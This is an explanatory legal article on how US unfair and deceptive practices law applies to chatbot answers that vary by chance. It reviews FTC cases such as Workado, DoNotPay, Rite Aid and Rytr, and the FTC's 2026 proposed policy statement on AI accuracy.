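# Applying unfair and deceptive practices law to AI outputs that vary by chance

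## The law of unfair and deceptive practices, and why model answers vary

Consumer protection law in the United States rests on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress added this ban in 1938, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Every state has a similar statute. For most of their history, these laws dealt with advertisements, labels, sales pitches and warranties, which stay much the same from one customer to the next. The answers of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, vary more between customers.

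A hypothetical online shop has a chatbot on its website and accepts returns of full-price goods within 30 days and of sale goods within 14. In one month, 10,000 customers ask the chatbot how long they have to return a sale item. It correctly tells 9,700 of them that they have 14 days and wrongly tells the other 300 that they have 30. Some of the 300 send their items back in the third week and get no refund. Nobody at the shop or at the developer, the company that built the model, wrote or wanted the false answer. Whether the shop has broken the law depends on two separate tests, one for deception and one for unfairness.

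### Deception

The working definition of deception comes from a letter to a congressional committee, in which the FTC (1983) drew together its past cases. Two commissioners dissented, but the agency and the courts still use the definition. It has three elements:

- A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. A false price tag is a representation; silence about a serious defect is an omission.
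- The FTC judges the message through the eyes of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Someone who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark has no complaint about a pastry from Ohio. Where a seller aims at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the ordinary member of that group sets the standard.
- The point must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. A false claim about battery life is material, and a false claim about the colour of the delivery van is not.

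The shop would have difficulty arguing that the false sentence was immaterial, because the FTC presumes that express claims and information about cost are material. Nor is it foolish to believe what a shop's own website displays about its refunds. The test is harder to apply when the message changes. The pastry example comes from *Heinz W. Kirchner*, a 1963 decision in which the FTC refused to hold sellers liable when only "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the audience misunderstands a claim. That reasoning assumes that all readers see the same message. Here, the 300 customers correctly understood a false sentence that the other 9,700 never saw.

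One can count the 300 as 3% of an audience, or treat each false answer as a complete message to an audience of one. The FTC had no reason to choose in 1983, but the choice now affects disputes over net impression, the overall message that a consumer takes from a communication. The word "likely" in the definition does not settle the choice. It means the FTC need only show that the message would probably mislead a reasonable person who received it, not that anyone was in fact deceived. It leaves open how probable it must be that a customer receives the message.

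### Unfairness

Congress added the test for unfairness to the statute in 1994. Under section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The test follows a letter from the FTC (1980) to two senators, and a case in that letter illustrates all three parts. Servicemen from the Holland Furnace company took apart customers' home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy services or parts. The customers lost money, they could hardly avoid the loss once their furnaces were in pieces, and the tactic did not benefit consumers or competition.

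The refund case is harder to decide. A lost refund is a loss of money, the usual form of substantial injury, and the FTC wrote in 1980 that a small harm to a large number of people can be enough (how the law treats a rare harm is disputed separately). The customers could have checked the shop's returns page. But the FTC also noted that consumers could avoid almost any injury by taking extreme steps, such as hiring experts to test every product, and it did not expect that of them. The harm must also be weighed against the benefit to the 9,700 people who got a correct answer at once. The FTC counts the burden of a remedy too, including weaker incentives to innovate.

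This weighing is the main difference between unfairness and deception. A shop that misleads customers about refunds cannot defend itself against a deception charge by pointing out that its chatbot is useful to everyone else, though that is one of its better arguments against an unfairness charge.

### Why good faith is no defence

Neither test requires intent. Sayyed (2026) notes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that a company's motive is irrelevant to deception under settled law, citing a 2005 federal appeals decision. The same holds for airlines, which Section 5 places outside the FTC's authority. The Department of Transportation regulates them under two nearly identical tests, and under its rule, "Proof of intent is not necessary" (eCFR, *Policies relating to unfair and deceptive practices*).

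Companies sometimes describe AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, as if the agents were responsible. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected that view at a public event in September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson compared agents to ordinary tools, saying that when a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

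Knowledge still matters in two ways. The FTC presumes that a claim is material when the seller knew or should have known that it was false, and most civil penalties depend on what the company knew. A shop that reads its chat logs, finds the 300 false answers and leaves the chatbot running is in a worse legal position, although the definition of deception is the same whether or not it knew.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC released a draft that seems to point to the opposite conclusion, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the FTC's announcement (2026), the draft concerns companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. Sayyed says a footnote in the draft distinguishes such steering from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) that arise from the limits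 of the technology.

If motive is irrelevant, a hallucination's innocence cannot be the reason for that line. A better reason is that the FTC reads AI marketing as promising that the systems aim for the best output possible "given technological and resource constraints", and an error caused by those constraints does not break that promise. The shop's chatbot made a different and much more definite promise about 30 days, so the footnote probably doesn't help the shop much.

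### Who enforces the rules, and with what

The FTC's basic tool is the cease and desist order. It issues a complaint, holds a hearing and, if it finds a violation, issues the order. The company then has sixty days to ask a federal court of appeals for review. Companies often settle by accepting a consent order, which binds them without a court ruling on the facts.

Money is harder to get. Section 5 allows civil penalties in three situations:

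- A company violates a final order against it.
- A company breaks an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, and it knew or plainly should have known that the rule forbade its conduct.
- A company does something that the FTC has already condemned in a final order, even one against somebody else, and has actual knowledge that the practice is unlawful. Consent orders do not count for this purpose, so a string of settlements with AI companies puts no other company at risk of penalties.

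The statute sets the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation, which the FTC raises for inflation. A first false answer about refunds normally meets none of the three grounds for a penalty. If a shop is already under an order, the statute leaves room to argue over whether 300 false answers are 300 violations or one continuing failure, in which each day counts as a separate violation.

The FTC used to seek refunds more directly, by suing in federal court under Section 13(b) of the Act, which authorizes permanent injunctions, and asking the judge to make the company pay as well. This was the agency's main way of getting money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), unanimously throwing out a $1.27 billion award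 against a payday lender. It held that Section 13(b) does not authorize restitution or disgorgement (the surrender of unlawful gains).

The FTC must now go through Sections 5 and 19. Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that this means first winning a cease and desist order in the agency's own proceedings. Where no FTC rule covers the conduct, Section 19 also requires the agency to satisfy a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An unintended chatbot error will rarely meet that standard. So although the FTC doesn't have to prove intent to get an order to stop, in most cases it can't get much more than that.

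State law fills part of the gap. State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection statutes and can generally ask a court for penalties and refunds without first obtaining an administrative order. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, but most state statutes let them sue, and some provide fixed minimum sums or multiplied damages. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) pointed out in its comments on the 2026 proposed statement that courts have not read the FTC Act as barring all state rules. The 300 customers are more likely to recover money through a state case than a federal one. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) call the American arrangement a fragmented patchwork, flexible but without coherent safeguards against harm from hallucinations, which is a fair description of the remedies at least.

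### Why a model's answers vary

A language model produces text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each piece in its vocabulary, based on the instructions and any documents from the operator (the business that puts the model in front of consumers, here the shop), the customer's question, and the reply so far. Software then draws one piece at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the reply, and the process repeats.

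Suppose a model has written "You can return sale items within" and gives "14" a probability of 97% and "30" a probability of 3%. About three customers in a hundred will wrongly be told that they have 30 days. The false sentence looks just like the true one, and the rest of the reply will tend to fit the wrong number. A customer who asks only once can't tell that the number was chosen by chance.

Errors can come from a system's sources as well as from chance. According to the commentary *New sources of inaccuracy*, in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers and presented it as fact. The commentary attributes such errors to probabilistic systems that have no understanding of accuracy and no intent to deceive.

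An operator can turn the randomness down, or turn it off by making the software always take the most probable piece. With it off, the same input yields nearly the same reply every time. But customers word the same question differently. One asks "what's the return window on sale boots?" and another writes "got these boots in the sale three weeks ago, I can still send them back, right?" The second wording shifts the probabilities, perhaps towards yes. Earlier messages in the conversation and changes to the shop's instructions shift them too. Errors then depend on phrasing instead of chance, and the shop still cannot easily predict which customers will get one.

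For this reason an error rate, the share of answers that are false or harmful, applies to a particular kind of question and user rather than to the product as a whole. Suppose the shop's chatbot errs on 0.1% of questions about deliveries, 0.5% of questions about ordinary returns and 3% of questions about sale returns. In a normal month these make up 80%, 18% and 2% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 0.23%. In January, after the sales, the mix is 50%, 20% and 30%, and the overall rate more than quadruples to 1.05%, although the model has not changed.

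Small tests mislead in a similar way. If the true error rate is 3%, an employee who tries the sale question 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing no errors.

Answers to some questions have no error rate because the questions have no correct answer. Sayyed argues that accuracy is a usable benchmark for factual queries, but that no agency can establish as fact what the best advice about a marriage would have been. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a blog post from the law firm ZwillGen, goes further and accuses the FTC of misunderstanding both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Questions about refund rules are among the easier cases because they have correct answers.

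### Claims about a model and statements by it

Two kinds of statement can mislead the shop's customers. The first is a claim about the product, such as an advertisement that the assistant "answers every returns question correctly". A person approved the claim and every visitor sees the same words, so ordinary deception law applies without adjustment. The rule of substantiation also applies, which requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Because error rates depend on the questions and who asks them, a claim of "99% accurate" is hard to substantiate until the company specifies both.

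When an AI product tells a customer "You have 30 days to return sale items," the product itself is making the statement. No person approved it, and few customers saw it. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI initiatives largely focused on deceptive claims about what AI can do, whereas the 2026 proposed statement addresses how the systems themselves behave. Even under the proposed statement, a charge would rest on a mismatch between the outputs and what the company had led consumers to expect.

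Deceptive advertising of a chatbot and false answers from it can overlap. A shop that advertises its chatbot without disclosing a known weakness on sale returns may have deceived by omission, and the false answers are then evidence about the advertising. The subject of the answer also matters. A shop chatbot's misstatement of the refund rule concerns the purchase the customer is making, but it is much less obvious that a general-purpose assistant's wrong date for a battle bears on any decision about a product or service.

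Lawyers and scholars disagree about which of these sentences the law covers. The narrowest view is that only a company's claims about its model can be deceptive. Others hold that a chatbot's false answer is the company's own statement, as a sales clerk's would be. A third group treats harmful answers as a failure of reasonable care, which brings them under the unfairness test. Opponents of broad liability argue that free speech law limits all such legal claims. Some of them argue that Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for content that others provide, does too.

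## What the FTC's past algorithm cases decided

The rival views all rely on the same few FTC cases about algorithms. Nearly all of these cases ended in consent orders, so the complaints are allegations and the orders are terms that a company agreed to. The cases are still the best guide to what the agency is willing to charge, and on what theory.

### False claims about accuracy

The FTC usually targets companies that advertised how well their AI products worked without evidence to support their claims. Sayyed cites the Workado, DoNotPay, Evolv and IntelliVision cases as ordinary applications of deception law.

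Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that highlighted the sentences in a customer's text that it judged likely to be AI-generated. From November 2022 to June 2024, its advertisements put the tool's accuracy at 98% or 98.3% and said it was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built and trained the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it online. They trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4, which Workado's advertisements also named. Workado did not test the tool for the uses it advertised. It took the 98.3% figure from the students' published results on academic text, although its customers typically submitted marketing copy and other plain prose.

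The students had also published results for non-academic text, and those were much worse. The model's best result on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5% correct, and it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC has sometimes confused these two figures. Its press release gave 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, and its complaint said that someone checking AI-written marketing copy would do barely better with the detector than with a coin toss. But a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. If half of the students' test texts were human and both figures come from the same test, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human texts, since 96% and 53% average about 74.5%.

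The 98% that Workado advertised should be compared with 53% only for customers who submitted AI-written, non-academic text. For a mixed batch, the fair comparison is with 74.5%, which is still far below the advertised figure. Workado took a real result for one kind of text and advertised it for another. A shop that copied a developer's benchmark score into its own advertising would risk the same mistake if its customers' questions were unlike the benchmark's.

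The FTC approved the final order against Workado 3–0 in August 2025. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). It may not make claims about how well any product detects AI-generated content unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes an unusual duty to post a description of that evidence on the product's web page within a day of making such a claim. Workado must also keep the evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance. The order generally lasts 20 years. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy for the detector, so Workado may sell one that misses half of all AI-written text as long as it does not claim otherwise.

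Of the four companies, only DoNotPay sold a chatbot, a subscription service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, quoted its promises that customers could "sue anyone at the press of a button" and "Generate Perfectly Valid Legal Documents in No Time". The company also claimed to check a small business's website for breaches of federal and state law using only the owner's email address.

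Global Relay's *FTC finds "world's first robot lawyer" failed to live up to its claims* reports that DoNotPay's service ran on a language-processing model connected to ChatGPT, and that nobody had trained it on a comprehensive, current collection of laws and court decisions. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer and never hired lawyers to check its output. Unlike in the Workado case, the FTC therefore had no measured performance to compare with the claim. It did not need a measurement, because DoNotPay had no evidence for its claim and so failed the substantiation rule.

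The FTC knew of bad answers from DoNotPay's service. Global Relay reports that subscribers complained that the service failed to ask for facts relevant to their contract claims, overlooked important legal issues and produced documents that were not fit for use. The FTC could have based a charge on those documents, but its charges covered only what DoNotPay had claimed about the service.

The FTC (2025) declined two requests to add requirements to the order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wanted the order to require clear warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before and after deployment, including audits from the developer of the underlying system. The FTC replied that the misconduct it had alleged was overstating what the service could do, and that a ban on unsupported claims was enough to address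 this.

DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may no longer advertise that an internet service performs any professional job as a human would unless it can prove the claim. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. All five commissioners, from both parties, voted for the final order in January 2025, and support for this type of case has not depended on who runs the agency.

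Evolv advertised that its AI scanners would detect weapons at the doors of schools and other venues while ignoring harmless belongings. In a lawsuit filed in Massachusetts in November 2024, the FTC alleged that the company could not support these claims. The FTC cited an October 2022 incident in which a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity and then had a false alarm rate of 50%. Reducing missed weapons usually increases false alarms, and vice versa, so a claim that a scanner is "accurate" means little unless the company gives both error rates. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection and let certain schools cancel their contracts.

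IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had no gender or racial bias, and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those images, and lacked adequate evidence for its accuracy claims. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory that tests such software, had not ranked IntelliVision's among its 100 best performers, and the software's error rates varied with a person's sex and region of birth. The January 2025 order bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or equal performance across groups without reliable tests to support them.

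### Harm from errors: Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about its facial recognition system and instructed employees not to reveal it. Because the company had made no claims about the system that the FTC could challenge as deceptive, the agency relied on unfairness. This became the FTC's main case about harm from an algorithm's mistakes.

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from about October 2012 to July 2020, according to the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi's summary of the allegations. The FTC's complaint of December 19, 2023 (FTC, 2023) alleges that Rite Aid built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes, and trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Cameras photographed everyone who came in, and software compared each face with the watchlist and gave every possible match a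 confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees got an alert on their phones, generally without the score. Most entries on the list came with instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020. In the same months, the software sent more than 5,000 alerts to stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the list. It sent more than 2,000 others that were very unlikely to be correct, because they placed the same person in distant cities within a short time. A single image produced over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores in five days. Another, uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. These made up nearly 5% of all alerts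 in that period, which implies a total of somewhat more than 20,000.

Even so, the FTC never stated an overall error rate, and it could not have calculated one. Store employees were supposed to record the outcome of every alert, but they left about two thirds blank, and Rite Aid did not enforce the rule. The FTC made that gap part of its case. It alleged five failures to take reasonable measures:

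- Rite Aid did not assess or reduce the risks of misidentification, including higher risks for some races and for women. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the system listed a single risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".
- It did not test the software's accuracy before using it, or ask its vendors for test results, and it did not measure false matches during its pilot.
- It did not keep poor images off the watchlist, although it had rules on image quality and a vendor had told it that a poor photo made an entry useless.
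- It did not properly train or supervise employees. They were meant to get one or two hours of training, which barely mentioned false matches, and Rite Aid rarely checked that they had received it.
- It did not monitor accuracy once the system was running, and it had no procedure for tracking false matches or what employees did because of them.

Four of the five concern things Rite Aid should have done before or while using the system, however accurate it was, and the other, on image quality, concerns a known cause of errors. The theory resembles the one in the FTC's older data security cases, which treat a company's poor safeguards as the unfair practice. Under this theory, a company with a fairly high error rate could defend itself by showing that it had measured the problem and acted on it. Rite Aid had no such defence, because when it replaced its first vendor, it knew or should have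 known about the false matches and again asked for no evidence of accuracy.

Both of Rite Aid's vendors had disclaimed accuracy. The first vendor's contract said it made no promises about reliability and took no responsibility for misidentification. The second added a notice to its alerts saying that it had found a "PROBABLE match" and could not guarantee 100% accuracy. These disclaimers did not help Rite Aid, since the shoppers its employees stopped had never seen them. The FTC cited them as evidence that Rite Aid had been warned. The FTC did not sue the vendors. In the Workado and DoNotPay cases, too, it charged the business that sold the service to consumers, not those who had built the underlying model.

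The injuries to Rite Aid's shoppers were easy to understand. Employees followed them, searched them, accused them in front of family and colleagues, called the police and turned some away without their medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother told the company she missed work because the girl was so upset. In another case, the software matched a Black woman to an image that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and they called the police before they realized the mistake. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but only about 40% of the stores with facial recognition were.

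The FTC addressed the rest of the unfairness test in one sentence, asserting that benefits did not outweigh the harms without discussing what the system did to reduce theft. A court might have wanted more analysis, but Rite Aid was in bankruptcy and settled. The shop with the refund chatbot could say more about benefits, and the chatbot's mistakes cost people money instead of bringing the police.

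The order bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years, in its stores and online. The company had to destroy the photos and videos it had used in the system and anything built from them, including models and algorithms. According to HIPAA Journal, it had 45 days to do this and 60 days to identify third parties that had received the images and tell them to delete their copies.

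The other duties apply if Rite Aid uses any automated biometric security system, meaning one that relies on faces or other physical traits. According to FTC guidance for businesses, it needs solid proof that the system is accurate before deploying it. It must also run a monitoring programme, which the law firm Baker Botts describes as covering written assessments, safeguards, testing, training, documentation and evaluation. The programme has to address physical, financial and reputational harm, severe emotional distress, and any tendency to harm some groups more than others. If Rite Aid has reason to believe that inaccuracies are contributing to a risk of harm, it must shut the system down.

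Rite Aid must post clear notices in stores and online where people can read them before such a system collects their data. It must notify each person in writing when it adds them to the database or acts against them because of an alert. It must also investigate complaints about actions based on alerts and reply in writing. It may keep biometric information for no more than five years, with certain exceptions.

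The FTC separately alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 consent order on data security. The settlement requires the company to run an information security programme, have an outside assessor review it every two years, and have its chief executive certify compliance each year. Rite Aid paid no fine, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023). A federal judge entered the new order on February 26, 2024.

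DoNotPay's critics asked the FTC to impose some of the requirements it had imposed on Rite Aid a year earlier, mainly testing and audits, and the FTC refused. It fits each order to the charge, and its complaint against DoNotPay covered only the advertising, so it had little basis for ordering tests of DoNotPay's answers. Whether an operator must change its marketing or its system therefore depends on the legal theory behind the complaint.

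### Tools that could produce deception: Rytr

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 functions for writing text such as emails, story plots and reviews. In September 2024 the FTC charged the company over the review function, and in December 2025 the agency set aside its order.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr, a user could enter a few words and get a detailed review containing facts the user never supplied. In one session, the user entered "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the software wrote a review by a dog owner whose pet smelled better than ever, shed less and had a shinier coat. In another, it invented a roofer who had used a rival roofing company for over two years. These details resemble hallucinations, except that there were no facts for them to misstate until someone posted the text as a real review.

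According to the FTC's figures, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and 114 had generated more than 1,000. One subscriber produced over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches, and another over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The complaint charged Rytr with supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under this old doctrine, someone who gives others the means to mislead the public is also liable. Ferguson traces it to a 1922 Supreme Court case against a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool, which misled shoppers but not the retailers. The complaint also charged Rytr with unfairness, alleging that its review-generating function had little or no legitimate use, that fake reviews would lead people to waste money, and that consumers could not tell them from real ones. Rytr settled and agreed not to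 offer any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, noted that the FTC had not identified any published review that was written with Rytr. He argued that a customer could use the function for an honest first draft and then correct it. If a product with both lawful and unlawful uses were illegal because someone might lie with it, he wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable too. He read the precedents as making a supplier liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the particular customer will break the law. He also objected on free speech grounds.

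By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and his dissent had become the agency's position. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, he and Mark Meador, the only other sitting commissioner, declared that the complaint had never described a violation. They said that Rytr had not supplied deceptive marketing material, that its product was not deceptive in itself, and that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known customers were using reviews to deceive. They rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint did not show that any injury had happened or was likely, and did not account for the tool's benefits.

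The FTC also gave a policy reason for its Rytr decision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the agency to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy describes the Rytr decision as the first action under that instruction.

Each decision has a different weakness in its evidence. The 2024 decision lacked proof that the reviews were published, which tracing even a few of them to a public website would have supplied. However, it is hard to think of an honest reason to write 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month, and that volume could support a finding that Rytr had reason to know. The 2025 order's only response is that the FTC had never alleged this. Nobody argued for keeping the 2024 order, because Rytr, the only other party, agreed to its removal.

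Rytr gave drafts to subscribers, who decided whether to publish them, but a shop's chatbot answers the shop's own customers. To charge the shop with deception, the FTC would therefore not need the doctrine about supplying others with the means to deceive. The unfairness reasoning in Rytr applies more easily to the chatbot. The present commissioners would probably want evidence that wrong answers cause or are likely to cause losses, and they would weigh those losses against the benefits of the whole tool.

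### Deletion of models

Since 2019 the FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy algorithms as well as data. The first was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. Users were falsely told that the app would not collect their names or other identifying information. The company went bankrupt and did not contest the FTC's complaint. In December 2019 the commissioners found that it had deceived consumers and ordered it to delete the data and any work derived from the data, including algorithms.

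The next order, in 2021, was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had used faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. The consent order required it to delete the former users' photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

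In 2022 the government reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the companies had collected children's personal information without properly notifying parents and getting their consent. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty, deleted the data and destroyed any algorithms derived from it. The government could seek the penalty because the companies had allegedly broken an FTC rule on children's privacy.

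In these three cases, the companies had to delete their models because of how they had obtained or used the data, and nobody alleged that the models gave wrong results. The Rite Aid case, by contrast, was about errors, and the company also had to delete the models built from its images. But the data was at fault there too, because the images came from a secret surveillance programme and many were of poor quality.

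The case for deleting the model is weak when a shop's chatbot misstates a refund rule. The model did not learn the wrong answer from data that the shop took unlawfully, and the shop usually does not own the model. Rite Aid's duty to shut down an inaccurate system would fit better, because a shop could turn off its chatbot, or stop it answering questions about refunds, without anyone destroying a model that thousands of other businesses use.

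### What the record does not contain

No court has ruled on the merits in any of these cases. Workado, DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Everalbum and Rytr settled with the agency itself. Judges entered the orders against Rite Aid and Evolv, but they were approving settlements and did not decide whether the allegations were true. The Cambridge Analytica decision contains findings, but the commissioners made them without hearing a defence.

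Settlements let an agency try out a legal theory that might fail in court. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who dissented in the Rytr case, has written that it was "no coincidence" that the FTC had asserted a different new theory, unfair discrimination, only in consent orders, where no court would examine it. Her criticism applies equally to the theory behind the Rite Aid case. The amount of care that a company that uses an algorithm owes the public under Section 5 still rests on the FTC's allegations and one company's agreement to settle.

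As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any complaint that charges a company because a language model gave a consumer a false answer. DoNotPay and Rytr both involved language models and false or useless text, but the FTC charged DoNotPay over its advertising and Rytr over what its customers might do with the text. In January 2025, the agency announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing risks to young users, but it did not publish the complaint. The 2026 proposed statement is a draft policy, not a case.

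The orders also set no maximum error rate. Workado must have evidence for whatever accuracy it claims, and Rite Aid must have proof that a future system is accurate. None of these cases settled how to count the refund chatbot's 300 false answers. In the advertising cases, every visitor could see the same claim, and in Rite Aid the FTC did not need to show that anyone had been misled.

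## The view that only a company's claims about its model can deceive

Supporters of the narrowest view hold that deception law applies to a language model only when the company misdescribes it, for instance by understating how often it fails. They regard a false answer that nobody chose as a fault in the product, like a kitchen scale reading 510 grams for a 500-gram bag of flour. Few people would say the scale's maker had deceived the buyer just because the reading was wrong, but if the box promised accuracy to one gram, the buyer could complain about that promise.

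The best argument for this view starts from the fact that a statement can be legally deceptive without any intent to deceive. If every false answer that mattered to a customer were a deceptive statement, a developer would break the law the first time its model gave one, whatever care it had taken and whatever it had told its users. No developer can build a general-purpose model that never errs, so the rule would come close to a ban on selling them. A company's claims about its model are different, because a person approves each one and can check it against test results before publishing it. The substantiation rule already sets out what evidence the company needs, and the FTC has enforced it against Workado, DoNotPay and others.

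The view also leaves people free to buy imperfect products. Suppose one developer sells a cheap model that gets 8% of factual questions wrong, and says so prominently. Another sells a model that gets 2% wrong but advertises a 1% error rate. Under this view, only the second developer has deceived anyone, even though its model makes a quarter as many errors. The first developer's customers knew what they were paying for and could decide to check the answers or use the model only for rough drafts.

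ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to law, accepts deception cases over false advertising of an AI product's material attributes but opposes most of what goes further. ZwillGen reaches a similar position from an engineering perspective. It recommends asking what a company claims about its system and whether the company has tested the claim. Answering those questions doesn't require the FTC to decide what a model should have answered.

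### What the FTC proposed in 2026

The FTC's 2026 proposed statement is the closest thing to an official version of this view, although the FTC goes further than ICLE would like. The draft began as part of a dispute with the states. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models when state laws require changes to their "truthful outputs". The FTC released the draft after a 2–0 vote and published it in the Federal Register on July 7, 2026, at 91 FR 41638. This origin helps explain why the FTC devotes most of the text to deliberate distortion and covers ordinary mistakes in a footnote.

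The reasoning starts with an implied promise of the best output possible "given technological and resource constraints". The FTC inferred this promise partly from AI companies' marketing. According to PPC Land's *FTC Move Could Force Colorado to Rewrite New AI Bias Law* (2026), the examples included Anthropic's description of its Claude model as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also reasoned that because people use these systems to solve problems, a company that offers one implies that it will try to solve the problem the user gives it.

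The FTC then treats this promise as material. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that consumers use such claims to judge which system suits their purpose, so a false one may lead them to pay for a service that does not behave as advertised, or to rely on answers that are worse than they think.

In the FTC's account, a company breaks the promise by steering its system, without telling users, towards an objective they neither asked for nor expect. The central example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices". The FTC lists several possible motives, including public pressure, the developer's own politics and fear of liability under a state law, and holds that none is a defence.

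The FTC has Colorado in mind. The state's original AI law imposed a broad duty to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts, meaning worse results for some groups than for others. In May 2026 the legislature replaced that law with a version that takes effect in January 2027, but the FTC wrote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". The FTC thinks a developer might quietly make its model less accurate to avoid being sued in Colorado, and that Section 5 would override a state law that required this.

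Consumer groups and a former FTC official rejected that last step. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argued that obeying a state consumer protection law is not deceptive and that only Congress can displace such laws. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to early 2021, argued that deception is a mismatch between what a company represents and what it does, so a company can follow Colorado's law without deceiving anyone if it discloses what it has done.

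The FTC accepts that disclosure can cure the problem. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC requires a clear and conspicuous notice that the system puts certain objectives ahead of what users request or expect, but gives little guidance on what would satisfy this in practice. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

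The FTC also leaves some forms of steering out of its theory. According to Sayyed, it exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce speech that the First Amendment does not protect in footnote 40. It concedes in the main text that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that this often matches what consumers expect. In footnote 45, it takes no position on unfairness.

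Consumer Finance Monitor reports that, in footnote 46, the FTC says it does not believe hallucinations "in and of themselves" raise Section 5 issues, but that a company may still be deceiving people if it misrepresents how likely they are. Under this footnote, a developer has not deceived its users merely because its model gives false answers to 3% of medical questions. But if it has measured 3% and advertises "under 1%", it has probably broken the law. This applies the claims-only view to error rates, and a company can comply by measuring carefully and reporting what it finds.

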